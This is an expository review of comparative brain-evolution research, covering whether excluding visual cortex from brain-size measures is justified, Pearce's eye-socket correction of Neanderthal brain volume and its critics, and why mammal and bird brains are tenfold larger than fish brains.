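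More recent work also casts doubt on leaving V1 out. *Evolution of cortical geometry and its link to function, behaviour and ecology* mapped which parts of the cortical surface expanded in primates with large groups, then looked up the functions that brain-imaging studies associate with those parts. Several belonged to a network involved in thinking about oneself and others, as the social brain hypothesis would predict. But the expanded parts also strongly matched visual regions, including V1. This makes Joffe and Dunbar's clean split between input and processing harder to accept, although the methods differ too much for the result to count as a failed replication.

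### Does vision stop improving as V1 grows?

Measurements of eyesight can test the claim about a maximum useful size. In *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?*, De Sousa and Proulx (2014) compiled data on V1 volume, neuron number and visual acuity (the finest detail an animal can see). V1 ranges from 0.14 cubic centimetres in a mouse lemur to 15.24 in a human. Across 30 species, the number of neurons in V1 correlated strongly with its volume (*r* = 0.95). De Sousa and Proulx argue that a larger V1 can represent a scene in more detail because each neuron covers a smaller patch of it.

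Acuity also rose with V1 volume, growing as volume to the power 0.67 in 12 species (*R*² = 0.77). When de Sousa and Proulx corrected for similarities due to shared ancestry, the exponent fell to 0.46 and the fit became much weaker (*R*² = 0.38, *p* = 0.03). Doubling V1 volume goes with about 60% higher acuity before the correction and 40% after it.

So returns diminish, but these figures show no sign of a plateau. They don't quite refute Joffe and Dunbar, who were mainly concerned with the largest brains, because a single line fitted to 12 species of all sizes could easily miss a plateau among the largest. Some of the improvement may also come from the eye, since larger eyes resolve finer detail and tend to go with a larger V1.

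V1 size still seems to make some difference at the human end of the range. De Sousa and Proulx cite a study by Schwarzkopf and colleagues in which people with a smaller V1 were fooled more by two size illusions. A larger V1 apparently lets people judge an object with less interference from its surroundings. This is an advantage in perception, and the result does not link it to better reasoning.

### Barton's case for vision

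The anthropologist Robert Barton has long argued that vision helps to explain why primates have large brains. In a 1998 paper, *Visual specialization and brain evolution in primates*, Barton studied the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1. It has separate layers for two pathways, the parvocellular, which carries fine detail and colour, and the magnocellular, which is more sensitive to motion. Evolutionary increases in the number of parvocellular neurons correlated with larger brains, fruit-eating and larger social groups, but changes in the magnocellular layers did not. The correlation with group size is hard to reconcile with Joffe and Dunbar's results, which showed no such link for the parts of the visual system close to the eye.

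Barton (2004), in *Binocularity and brain evolution in primates*, proposed that the demands of binocular vision explain the visual expansion. Primates have forward-facing eyes with overlapping fields of view, and the brain needs a lot of neural tissue to compare the two images and judge depth. Barton found that as the eye sockets came to face further forward, visual brain structures expanded and the whole brain grew with them. The pattern held across primates and within each of their two main branches, and the visual expansion was again specific to the parvocellular pathway. A later comparison with other mammals, *Comparative volumetric analyses of the retinogeniculostriate pathway in mammals*, found the link between forward-facing eyes and brain size in monkeys and apes, but a weaker one in lemurs and their relatives.

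Fossils also support this. *The Eyes Had It* reports that a team led by Richard Kay of Duke University studied casts of the inside of primate skulls. According to the Helena Independent Record, the team found no sign of the dramatic, separate expansion of the frontal lobes that some earlier researchers had proposed. The large expansions were in the occipital, parietal and temporal regions, which do much of the brain's visual processing, and they date back at least 33 million years. But the parietal and temporal lobes also have non-visual functions, and a skull cast can't show what the brain tissue was doing.

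Barton's results and Joffe and Dunbar's are partly compatible, since better vision could have driven the growth of primate brains even if most social thinking happens in the tissue outside V1. They conflict over what subtracting V1 achieves. Barton and Barrett (2025) regard sensing and moving as part of cognition. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, they point out that signals from the eyes reach temporal, parietal and even frontal cortex. They think this is very likely why the supposedly non-visual cortex expands along with V1 and the visual relays. If they are right, subtracting V1 removes the first stage of vision but leaves most of the later stages in the "processing device".

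### How much of the cortex is visual

In macaques, the monkeys that vision researchers have studied most, V1 takes up 13% of the surface of the cortex. In *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, Van Essen puts all mainly visual cortex at 52%. Touch and the other body senses take up 10%, movement 8% and hearing 3%. Another 25% has mostly cognitive or emotional functions.

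Subtracting V1 therefore removes only a quarter of a macaque's visual cortex. This leaves 87% of the neocortex, which Joffe and Dunbar's method would label the processing device. Other visual areas make up 39 of those 87 percentage points, or about 45% of the remainder.

Humans devote a smaller share of the cortex to vision, about 20% to 30% according to *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems of the human and macaque brains*. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* estimates that V1 makes up 1.5% of the grey matter, and the surface measurements discussed below suggest 1.5% to 3% of the area. After subtracting V1, roughly 18% to 29% of the remaining human cortex is still visual. The makeup of "non-V1 neocortex" therefore differs considerably between the two species, with a larger visual share in the macaque.

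The wider boundary has its own problems. Van Essen stresses that the borders between visual cortex and its neighbours are not sharp, because functions mix in the zones between them. The 52% figure also depends on a classification that counts two frontal-lobe areas as visual, including area 46, which is part of the prefrontal cortex. Subtracting all visual cortex on this definition would remove some of the tissue most often associated with planning and reasoning. The percentages come from an atlas of a single macaque hemisphere, although V1 can vary in size twofold or more between individuals.

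The size of visual areas also varies between people, especially in later areas. In a study of 24 people, *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision* reports that V1 varied about twofold, while one pair of visual maps in the parietal lobe varied more than eightfold. An average share for "the visual cortex" is therefore a much rougher estimate for an individual than an average share for V1.

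### Why V1 has more neurons than its area suggests

These are shares of surface area. Shares of neurons differ because V1 has more neurons per square millimetre than the rest of the cortex. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* includes counts for an owl monkey, a small nocturnal species. Its V1 had about 159,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface, compared with 106,000 for its cortex as a whole. The total number of cells per square millimetre was nearly the same, but 58% of the cells in V1 were neurons, compared with 39% across the cortex.

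The neurons in V1 are also smaller. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex* found the same dense packing in chimpanzees. It notes that small neurons tend to receive fewer connections, so researchers think they are less likely to transform the incoming signal much. Van Essen, Donahue and colleagues (2016) report in *Parcellations and connectivity patterns in human and macaque cerebral cortex* that macaque neurons in temporal and prefrontal cortex have several times as many spines (the small bumps where most incoming connections attach) as those in V1. Counting neurons therefore makes V1 look more important than counting connections would.

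A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Van Essen and colleagues give the macaque neocortex about 1.4 billion neurons and 105 square centimetres of surface per hemisphere, which works out at about 133,000 neurons per square millimetre. The human figures are 8 billion and 973 square centimetres, or about 82,000 per square millimetre. (The chapter prints values about ten times lower and describes the human cortex as having "about fourfold more neurons", but its own totals give 5.7 times as many.)

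There are two ways to get from here to V1's share of the neurons:

- If V1 is 1.5 times as dense as the cortical average per unit of surface, as in the owl monkey, it holds about 19% of a macaque's cortical neurons and 2% to 4% of a human's.
- *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of V1, a value that studies have reported for mice, marmosets, macaques and chimpanzees. With a cortical depth of 1.9 millimetres in macaques and 2.5 in humans, this gives about 27% and 7% to 13%.

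The second set is probably too high. V1 is thinner than most of the cortex, and de Sousa and Proulx report that neuron density falls as V1 gets larger, so the human density may well be below 150,000. Still, by both methods, V1's share in macaques is well above 13% when measured in neurons. The human share also rises, but it starts so low that subtracting V1 still removes a far larger share of the macaque total.

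Neuron density also complicates comparisons between primates and other mammals. Srinivasan, Carlo and Stevens (2015), in *Predicting visual acuity from the structure of visual cortex*, confirmed a disputed claim from 1980 that a square millimetre of visual cortex has 2.5 times as many neurons in primates as in non-primates. Subtracting equal areas of visual cortex from a monkey and a cat would therefore remove far more neurons from the monkey.

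### From macaque to human

Joffe and Dunbar's two devices suggest that visual cortex should have changed little while the rest of the human neocortex expanded. Meyer, Martynek and colleagues (2025), in *Expansion of a conserved architecture drives the evolution of the primate visual cortex*, tested where visual cortex expanded. Comparing cortex between species is hard because the same fold or location may have different functions in each. Many visual areas, however, contain a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points on the cortex, and researchers can find the edges of each map where its layout reverses. Meyer and colleagues used these maps to match visual areas in macaques and humans, then compared their surface areas.

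The human visual cortex was larger than the macaque's mainly because maps found in both species were bigger in humans, and much less because humans had additional maps. The increases were largest in later visual areas, particularly in the parietal lobe. Newborn humans already showed the same relative sizes as adults, so years of reading or handling tools can't explain the pattern. An earlier atlas study, *Mapping visual cortex in monkeys and humans using surface-based atlases* (2001), had also pointed to a large expansion of human extrastriate cortex.

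Meyer and colleagues then combined results from many brain-imaging studies and found that the most expanded areas are associated with cognitive functions beyond vision, which Barton and Barrett list as spatial attention, visually guided movement, working memory and numerical processing. This is evidence against treating extrastriate cortex as a mere input device. But imaging shows only that an area is active during a task, not that the task needs it, and most such tasks present their material on a screen. The matching of areas is also open to challenge. Duyck, Braunlich and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Cross-Species Common Space Approach to Relate Macaque and Human Retinotopic Cortex*, note that researchers dispute which areas correspond even at early stages of vision.

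Barton and Barrett cite the study's figures that macaque V1 is 51% of the size of human V1, while macaque extrastriate cortex is only 14% of the size of human extrastriate cortex. Human V1 is therefore about twice as large as macaque V1, and human extrastriate cortex is about seven times as large as the macaque's.

The 51% figure looks reasonable when checked against surface areas. Taking 13% of Van Essen and colleagues' 105 square centimetres gives a macaque V1 of about 14, so at 51% human V1 should be about 27. If the human volume in de Sousa and Proulx's data covers both hemispheres, it implies a similar area, about 30 square centimetres per hemisphere at a depth of 2.5 millimetres. The study of mice, marmosets and humans used only 14.7, which looks low and would make human V1 hardly larger than the macaque's.

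A similar check supports the 14% figure. Macaque extrastriate cortex covers about 41 square centimetres, so the figure implies about 290 for humans. Adding V1 brings the visual share of the human cortex to about 33%. This is slightly above the usual range of 20% to 30%, but close enough given that the macaque total includes areas without clear maps, which Meyer and colleagues' method can't match. A single figure for extrastriate cortex also doesn't show how much growth varied between areas, with the parietal areas growing most.

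The human cortex as a whole is 9.3 times the area of the macaque's. A sevenfold expansion is large compared with V1's but below the average for the cortex, so the rest must have grown even more. The table shows how many times larger the human neocortex is under each boundary.

| What is counted | By surface area | By number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neocortex | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Neocortex without V1 | about 10.4 | about 7 |
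| Neocortex without any visual cortex | 13.5 to 15.4 | about 9 to 11 |

The last row assumes that 20% to 30% of the human cortex is visual. Its neuron figures also assume that neuron density is uniform outside V1, which is only roughly true, because it is lower in the areas associated with higher cognition. The second row is nearly the same whichever estimate of human V1 is used.

Humans lead in every row, and no weight on the visual cortex could change that, because their lead in total area is about 870 square centimetres and their lead in visual area is at most about 240. Subtracting V1 widens the relative gap by about 12% when measured by area and by roughly 20% to 30% when measured by neurons. Subtracting all visual cortex widens it by 45% to 65% by area and by more than half by neurons.

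Excluding visual cortex also affects how steeply ability seems to rise with brain size. Between these two species, neocortical area without V1 grows as total area to the power 1.05, and area without any visual cortex grows as total area to the power 1.17 to 1.23. If some ability grew as total area to the power 0.3, it would grow as non-V1 area to the power 0.29, or as non-visual area to the power of about 0.25. Each doubling of the counted cortex would then seem to come with a slightly smaller increase in ability. Two species can't establish a trend, but Barton and Barrett note that V1 takes up a smaller share of larger primate brains generally, which suggests that excluding it would lower the exponent across primates too.

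The choice of boundary could matter more for rankings among species with brains of similar size. Day-active primates tend to have a larger V1 than nocturnal ones, so if two such species had the same total neocortex, subtracting V1 would rank the nocturnal one first. That ranking would be more accurate if the nocturnal species also did better on cognitive tests. Leaving out V1 is easier to justify than leaving out extrastriate cortex, because V1 has clear borders and its small neurons probably do little beyond early vision. Extrastriate cortex contains most of the visual tissue, but it also seems to do some of the non-perceptual processing that the subtraction is meant to preserve.

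## Neanderthals and modern humans: correcting brain size for vision

Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, were close relatives of modern humans and had brains about as large as those of modern humans of the same period. Anatomists can measure V1 in living primates, but no Neanderthal brain survives, so they have to infer the size of a Neanderthal's visual cortex from the skull. In 2013, Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar inferred it from the eye sockets. They concluded that more of the Neanderthal brain than of the modern human brain served vision and the body, which left less for everything else.

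Pearce's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Latitude on Hominin Social Network Maintenance* (2013), gives the fullest account of the method. The figures below come from the thesis and differ very slightly from the published ones because the thesis uses different eye-socket data for macaques.

### From eye socket to visual cortex

The main comparison covers 32 modern humans and 13 Neanderthals, all between 27,000 and 75,000 years old. Casts of the inside of their skulls gave average volumes of 1,474 cubic centimetres for the modern humans and 1,473 for the Neanderthals. Pearce then adjusted these volumes in several steps:

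1. To correct for body size, Pearce multiplied each volume by the ratio of living people's body mass to the fossil group's, raised to the power 0.646.
2. The height of the eye socket was known for a smaller set of skulls of all dates, 12 Neanderthals and 15 modern humans. It averaged 36.4 millimetres in the Neanderthals and 30.6 in the modern humans.
3. An equation fitted to five primate species converted socket diameter, *d*, into the surface area of V1 and its neighbour V2.
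4. Pearce multiplied this area by an assumed thickness of 2 millimetres to get the volume of grey matter, and added white matter (the wiring underneath) using a second equation, fitted to 21 primate species.
5. Pearce subtracted the Neanderthals' surplus of visual cortex from their body-corrected volumes. Skulls without a usable socket got the average surplus for their period.

The equation in the third step is

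$$\log_{10}(\text{area}) = 4.33\,\log_{10}(d) - 1.99$$

with area in square millimetres and *d* in millimetres. For the average Neanderthal socket it gives about 59,000 square millimetres, or 118 cubic centimetres of grey matter. White matter brings the total to about 202. The average for the fossil modern humans was 92.

The rationale for the third step is that bigger sockets tend to hold bigger eyes (Pearce found this across 18 species of day-active primate), and bigger eyes tend to go with a larger visual cortex. The calculation itself does not use eye size.

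| Average volume (cm³) | Modern humans | Neanderthals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1,474 | 1,473 | less than 1 |
| Corrected for body mass | 1,332 | 1,254 | 78 |
| Corrected for body mass and vision | 1,332 | 1,130 | 203 |

The Neanderthal deficit comes entirely from the corrections, and the vision correction accounts for about 60% of it. With the body-mass correction alone, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

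Pearce also compared older skulls, from 76,000 to 200,000 years ago. In this group, Neanderthal brains were smaller even before correction, averaging 1,271 cubic centimetres against 1,536 for modern humans, but the sample has only eight Neanderthals and six modern humans. The corrected Neanderthal averages for the two periods are close, at 1,092 and 1,130. On this view, most of the later growth of the Neanderthal brain went to vision and the body.

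### From less brain to smaller groups

Pearce then applied Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links brain size to group size in primates. Earlier researchers had used total brain volume in equations that predict primate group size, and had found similar community sizes for Neanderthals and modern humans. Pearce used the adjusted volumes instead, and the results suggested that Neanderthal communities were smaller. Pearce also estimated, more cautiously, how many other minds each species could keep track of at once.

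The archaeological record seemed to fit, since Neanderthals moved materials over shorter distances and left fewer symbolic objects than modern humans, which some archaeologists take as signs of smaller social networks. In the Royal Society's *Neanderthal brains focussed on vision and movement* (2013), Pearce suggests that Neanderthals in smaller groups would have had fewer friends to help them in hard times, which may help to explain why they died out.

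This agreement gives the correction less support than it seems to, because part of the correction's appeal was that it could explain why brain size and archaeology gave different answers. The archaeology is therefore not a fully independent test. The argument also depends on the missing tissue coming from the parts of the brain that handle social life. Subtracting the visual areas leaves more than 1,200 cubic centimetres of Neanderthal brain, and the calculation doesn't show where in that remainder the shortage would fall.

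### How good is the visual estimate?

Pearce checked the estimates against brain scans of 99 living people, whose V1 and V2 averaged about 60 cubic centimetres and never exceeded 84. The smallest Neanderthal estimate is 144. Pearce regarded the fossil estimates as fairly accurate because those for modern humans were much closer to the scan measurements than the Neanderthal estimates were. But the equation probably overestimates visual cortex, because its estimates for fossil modern humans are about 50% higher than the volumes in recent people, while their cranial capacity was only about 7% larger.

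The result depends heavily on the exponent of 4.33. Neanderthal eye sockets were 19% taller, and 1.19 to the power 4.33 is 2.1, so the estimated visual cortex is about twice as large. The exponent comes from only five species, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.00 to 5.66, which would make the Neanderthal visual cortex 1.7 to 2.7 times the size of the modern human one. Pearce carried the error forward from each step to the next and got a range of 171 to 242 for the Neanderthal average and 78 to 109 for the modern human one. These ranges don't overlap, but they assume that the line fitted to the five species is the right one to use.

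The slope across primates is probably too steep for comparing Neanderthals with modern humans. Primate species with bigger eye sockets usually have bigger brains too, so some of the rise in visual cortex with socket size just reflects the rise in brain size. Neanderthals and modern humans had the same brain size, so comparing them requires a slope that holds brain size constant. Pearce reports that socket size still predicts V1 size in day-active primates after adjusting for body weight, but the equation used for the fossils doesn't include that adjustment.

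The estimate also depends on using socket height. The primate measurements were widths, which Pearce treated as equivalent to height because other primates have round sockets. Neanderthal sockets were 19% taller than those of modern humans but only 5% wider. Their area, measured in 6 Neanderthals and 10 modern humans, was 15% larger, which corresponds to a 7% difference in diameter. Using that diameter, the Neanderthal visual surface would be about 35% larger than that of modern humans, instead of more than twice as large.

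Body mass is uncertain too. Pearce had no individual body weights for most of these skulls and assigned each one the average for its period from an earlier study. The corrections imply that the Neanderthals were about 28% heavier than living people, and the fossil modern humans about 17%. The exponent of 0.646 is also far above van Schaik and colleagues' exponent of 0.27, and theirs should suit two such similar species well.

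Lastly, the two corrections overlap. The body-mass correction reduces the volume of the whole Neanderthal brain, including the visual cortex, by about 15%, but the vision correction then subtracts the visual surplus at its original size.

The table shows roughly how these choices change the gap of 203 cubic centimetres. The third row scales both visual estimates down by the factor that would bring fossil modern humans into line with living people.

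| Change | Gap (cm³) |
|---|---|
| Shrink the visual surplus along with the rest of the brain | about 180 |
| Use a body-mass exponent of 0.27 | about 160 |
| Scale visual estimates to match living people | about 160 |
| Use socket area instead of height | about 120 |
| All four | about 60 |

Neanderthals have the lower figure in every row, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. But a gap of 60 cubic centimetres would probably not be statistically significant with so few skulls. Even the small difference in raw volume is uncertain by about 100 cubic centimetres either way, which is more than that gap.

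The main problem with this correction is that it subtracts a quantity nobody has observed. Ströckens and colleagues could count the neurons in a crow's hyperpallium, and others can repeat the count. The share of a Neanderthal brain used for vision has to be predicted, and because the raw brain volumes of Neanderthals and modern humans are equal, any error in that prediction directly changes the difference between the corrected volumes. Such an estimate can support a claim about which group had the larger corrected volume if every reasonable version agrees, but it is a poor basis for calculating how many companions a Neanderthal could keep track of.

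### Were larger sockets about vision at all?

Pearce attributed the large sockets to dim light. Among recent humans, people from higher latitudes have larger eye sockets, and Neanderthals evolved in Europe while modern humans had come more recently from Africa. However, socket size did not rise with latitude among Neanderthals, perhaps because the few skulls came from a narrow range of latitudes. Neanderthals also generally had larger sockets than modern humans from the same latitude.

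The anthropologist Trenton Holliday objected that the analysis ignored face size. Neanderthals had big faces, and bigger faces have bigger eye sockets. In Hughes (2013), *From Neanderthal Skull to Neanderthal Brain?*, Holliday predicted that the difference in the visual brain would disappear if the analysis corrected for face size. Pearce replied that a larger socket still means a larger eye, whatever the reason.

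Pearce's thesis tests the objection, with mixed results. In the younger group, Neanderthal faces were about 32% taller and 14% wider than modern human faces. The ratio of socket height to face height was the same in both species, as was the ratio of socket width to face width. However, Neanderthals had taller sockets relative to face width, and modern humans had wider sockets relative to face height. Pearce attributed this to differences in shape that simple ratios can't separate.

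Older relatives had large eye sockets too. Pearce found them in *Homo heidelbergensis*, which the thesis treats as the ancestor of both species, and suggested that Neanderthals might simply have inherited a heavily built skull. *Icex*, which describes software for measuring cavities in scanned skulls, reports that Kabwe 1 has the largest sockets in its fossil sample. Kabwe 1 is a non-Neanderthal skull from Zambia, well inside the tropics, so dim northern light is unlikely to explain the size of its sockets.

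### Does more vision leave less for everything else?

If two brains have equal volume and one has more visual cortex, the rest of that brain must be smaller. But as a visual system evolves to be larger, it could enlarge the whole brain instead of displacing other tissue.

Pearce's data on recent humans suggest that the whole brain is larger in people with larger visual systems. Eye socket volume and brain volume are both about 20% greater in Scandinavians than in Micronesians living near the equator. Other evidence Pearce cites points to a trade-off between brain areas. In brain scans, people with a larger V1 tended to have a smaller area at the very front of the prefrontal cortex, after adjusting for total cortex size. But Pearce also cites a study of skull casts that found relatively larger frontal lobes in Neanderthals, the opposite of what we would expect if they had less brain tissue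 for social cognition.

Neanderthals seem to have had smaller cerebellums than modern humans, which would free some room for other functions. Pearce added 33 cubic centimetres to each corrected Neanderthal volume to allow for this, and the deficit remained significant.

In 2015 Sarah Traynor, Alia Gurtov, Jess Hutton Senjem and John Hawks directly tested the link between eye sockets and social life by comparing socket diameter, group size and neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain) in 18 species of day-active primates. Species with larger sockets lived in larger groups. Socket diameter alone accounted for 29% of the variation in group size, but it explained no additional variation once the model included neocortex ratio. They concluded that we can't infer anything about Neanderthals' cognitive ability related to group size from their eye sockets.

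The positive correlation doesn't refute Pearce, Stringer and Dunbar, who were comparing two species with equally large brains. The second result is more relevant. If a larger visual system leaves less of the brain for social thinking, then species with larger sockets should live in smaller groups than others with the same neocortex ratio, and no such pattern appeared. But a sample of eighteen species could easily be too small to show a weak effect, and the neocortex ratio is a different measure from the total volume that Pearce and colleagues held equal.

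Dunbar, Pearce and Stringer (2016) complained in *Response to: Traynor et al.* of "errors and misconceptions" in the critique and restated their view that differences in Neanderthal brain structure must have affected community size. Traynor, Gurtov and colleagues (2016) answered in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*.

### Later evidence on Neanderthal brains

Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018) estimated brain regions differently in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*. They averaged the brains of 1,185 living people and digitally warped the result to fit four Neanderthal and four early modern human skulls. They found that Neanderthals had a relatively larger occipital region, at the back of the brain where V1 and V2 lie. The team, which included Stringer, cited this as support for Pearce's estimate.

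The support is limited. In their follow-up tests, only the cerebellum differed significantly between Neanderthals and both early and living modern humans. Their comparison of brain surfaces showed no significant occipital difference between Neanderthals and early modern humans, the two groups at issue here.

Their volumes also make Pearce's figure look too high. The occipital regions of living people averaged about 134 cubic centimetres, or perhaps 180 after allowing for white matter that the regional figures seem to leave out. Pearce's estimate for the average Neanderthal is 202 for V1 and V2 alone. An occipital lobe with room for that should stand out clearly in the shape of the skull. (The warping method has a blind spot of its own, since it starts from a human brain and can't detect a rearrangement that left the skull unchanged.)

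In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) asked whether differences of the size reported in 2018 would matter. They applied similar mapping to living people: 100 Han Chinese and 100 Americans of European descent, according to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*. These two groups differed more than Neanderthals and early modern humans had in 9 of 13 brain regions. From the weak relationship between brain anatomy and test scores in living people, they estimated the implied cognitive difference at 0.14 standard deviations or less, which is about two IQ points at most.

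Naomichi Ogihara, who co-wrote the 2018 study, responds in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. That may be true, but it is a much more modest claim than Pearce's numbers would support, which is that Neanderthals had about 15% less brain tissue available for other functions than modern humans did.

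Genetics offers more direct evidence about the trade-off, but on a tiny scale. In November 2026 Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo reported a DNA variant that some living people inherited from Neanderthals and that affects the occipital lobe. According to Live Science's *Neanderthal genes linked to lower risk of schizophrenia in modern humans*, each copy makes the lobe about 0.85 cubic centimetres smaller, the opposite of what the skulls suggested, and has no apparent link with intelligence. Neanderthals may well have carried other variants that enlarged the lobe. Even two copies change its volume by less than 2% of the visual surplus Pearce estimated, so the variant is weak evidence about how a surplus of that size would relate to intelligence.

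Geekweek's *Genetycy odkryli coś dziwnego w naszym DNA. Mamy to po neandertalczykach* describes a related study from April 2026 by Davide Marnetto's team, based on scans of nearly 40,000 people. One stretch of DNA had opposite effects on the cuneus, which is part of the visual cortex, and the precuneus, a neighbouring parietal area that Kochiyama and colleagues associate with mental imagery and memory. So visual cortex and neighbouring areas can grow at each other's expense, at least locally. However, this trade-off involves a parietal area, while Pearce's account of group size relies mostly on frontal regions.

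## Fish and mammals: what a tenfold difference in brain size is for

Neanderthals and modern humans had brains of equal size, so comparing them depended entirely on the corrections. By contrast, an average mammal or bird has a brain about ten times as large as that of an average fish or reptile of the same body size. Yet fish pass many tests that psychologists first designed for monkeys and apes. In *The Fish Challenge to Vertebrate Cognitive Evolution* (2025), Triki and colleagues suggest that most of the extra brain serves the senses and the control of movement.

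Some simpler explanations don't account for the tenfold difference in brain size. Mammals and birds are endotherms, which heat their own bodies, while most fish, amphibians and reptiles are ectotherms, which depend on their surroundings for warmth. But the regions that regulate temperature make up only a tiny part of a mammal's brain. Looser packing of neurons doesn't explain the difference either, since birds and mammals pack their neurons more densely than reptiles do (the figures for fish are less clear). Social life and diet also don't explain it. Forest duikers, which are solitary antelopes, and wildebeest, which mostly eat grass, have far larger brains for their size than fish with busy social lives or complicated diets.

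The tenfold difference is between averages. Bonin, Engle and Bshary point out in *Cognitive evolution in major vertebrate clades* that brain weight can also differ tenfold between two endotherms, or two ectotherms, of the same body weight.

### Tests that fish pass

One of these tests is the cylinder task, the self-control test with food in a transparent tube, which ravens always passed and parrots failed more than half the time. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* (Lucon-Xiccato, Gatto and Bisazza, 2017) reports that ten guppies, first trained with an opaque tube, succeeded in 53% of their first ten trials, compared with an average of 63% for 32 species of mammals and birds. A guppy's brain is less than a hundredth the size of the smallest brain in that group.

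The average is imprecise because only ten guppies were tested and their scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 74%. The guppies also did better than the parrots, which is another reason to doubt that the task measures general intelligence. Still, some guppies clearly could do the task, and guppies did about as well on a second one, in which twelve had to swim around a transparent barrier to join a group of other guppies. They succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials at first and in 49% over the last two days.

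Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, have produced more striking results. Some of their clients live near only one cleaner and have to wait their turn. Others range more widely and leave if they aren't served at once, so a cleaner gets more food by serving these visitors first. *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* (Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues, 2012) describes a test based on this choice, using two plates of the same food. An animal that started with the "visitor" plate could eat from both, but if it started with the other plate, the experimenters took the visitor plate away.

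All six adult cleaner wrasse learned to start with the visitor plate within 100 trials, with a median of 45. Two of four chimpanzees also learned, but none of the eight capuchin monkeys or four orang-utans did.

This doesn't mean that cleaner wrasse are more intelligent than apes, because adult cleaners face this choice constantly in the wild. Young cleaners rarely face it, and only one learned the task. In *From learning to reversal learning* (2025), only 3 of 14 dottybacks, reef fish that don't clean, learned to prefer the right plate, compared with 6 of 6 cleaner wrasse from the Philippines and 9 of 14 from Moorea in French Polynesia.

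The monkeys may not have looked at the plates. According to Bonin and colleagues, capuchins solved the problem when the colour of the food itself showed which item would disappear. The test therefore shows that a small brain can learn this rule, but it is a poor basis for ranking the species.

### Tests on which fish do worse

Fish are less good at keeping track of hidden objects. In one test, an animal watches food disappear behind one of two barriers and has to choose the right one. Triki and colleagues report that cleaner wrasse, guppies and African cichlids score between 50%, which is chance, and 75%. Primates, dolphins and birds score up to 90%.

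Fish also seem to remember less than mammals. In experiments that the zoologist Bernhard Rensch described in 1973, animals learned which of two shapes brought a reward, then learned further pairs. Trout, sticklebacks and iguanas remembered up to five pairs, while chickens, mice and rats remembered up to eight. One elephant remembered 22 without reaching a limit. But the best honeybees, with fewer than a million neurons each, remembered four. The three-pair difference between trout and rats is real, but it seems small given that mammals' brains are ten times as large for their body size.

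The most interesting difference is in *g*, the factor behind correlated test scores. Researchers have found it in every mammal species they have tested, including mice and rats. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022) looked for it in cleaner wrasse, using tests of flexibility, self-control and number discrimination, but the correlations between tasks were all close to zero, and some were negative. This result comes from one species and three tasks, so it could easily change with more data.

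### A hypothetical division of the brain

Triki and colleagues consider three ways to explain the tenfold gap, which could all be partly true:

- Endotherms might have the same abilities as fish but more of them, such as a larger memory.
- Endotherms might combine information across many kinds of task, which would explain why they have a *g* factor. Fish brains would be more modular, with separate abilities that don't rise and fall together.
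- Endotherms might need far more tissue for sensing, moving and coordinating the two.

They accept the first two but think these are highly unlikely to explain the whole gap. That is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much brain tissue a better memory or a *g* factor requires.

They then sketch what the tissue in each kind of brain might be used for. They assume that about half of an average fish brain does cognitive work in the narrow sense, and that an average endotherm needs the same amount of tissue for the same abilities. They also assign 5% of the endotherm brain to a larger memory and similar improvements, and another 5% to combining information. The table sets the fish brain at 1 unit and the endotherm brain at 10.

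| Function | Fish | Mammal or bird |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cognitive abilities | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger memory and similar improvements | counted above | 0.5 |
| Combining information across tasks | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Senses, movement and bodily functions | 0.49 | 8.5 |
| Total | 1 | 10 |

With these numbers, the last row accounts for about 89% of the gap. Triki and colleagues stress that the values are hypothetical and that the starting assumption of one half is somewhat arbitrary and possibly too high.

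The text of the article's preprint also contains an arithmetic slip. It gives half of the fish brain as "about one-tenth" of the endotherm brain, but that is the size of the entire fish brain. The correct share is 5%, as in the table. Using one-tenth would reduce the share of the gap due to the senses, movement and bodily functions to about 83%, so the proposal holds with either figure.

The one-tenth figure is still useful as an upper limit. Even if a fish used its whole brain for cognition, an endotherm could match it with a tenth of its own brain. This limit doesn't depend on the guess of one half, but it does assume that fish and endotherms have equivalent abilities and that a gram of brain does about as much processing in each.

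Subtracting the whole last row leaves the endotherm with 1.5 units and the fish with 0.51, which reduces the endotherm's lead from tenfold to about threefold. Subtracting only perception has a smaller effect. Triki and colleagues give the senses the largest share, followed by sensory-motor coordination and then pure motor control. They don't give numbers, but that order suggests that the senses take very roughly 30% to 40% of the endotherm brain. Subtracting this leaves the endotherm with 6 or 7 units, while the fish has at most 1. So even if the proposal is right, perception alone can't explain most of the gap, and movement must account for much of it.

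### Is the extra tissue really sensory and motor?

The proposal has some independent support. A study of birds that Triki and colleagues cite found that eye size and the shape of the beak and limbs predicted brain size. Once the analysis included these traits, social and environmental challenges had no direct link with brain size. Among snakes and lizards, species with reduced limbs have smaller brains for their size. Elephantfishes, which find prey by sensing electric fields, have brains as large for their bodies as those of average birds and mammals. Much of that brain size comes from a huge cerebellum that processes electric signals.

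Life on land may explain why mammals and birds needed much larger brains than fish. Even in clear reef water, an animal can see only about 10 to 30 metres, whereas on land it may spot a predator kilometres away. Land animals also have to support their own weight and place their limbs on uneven ground, and fast runners and fliers have little time to correct a mistake.

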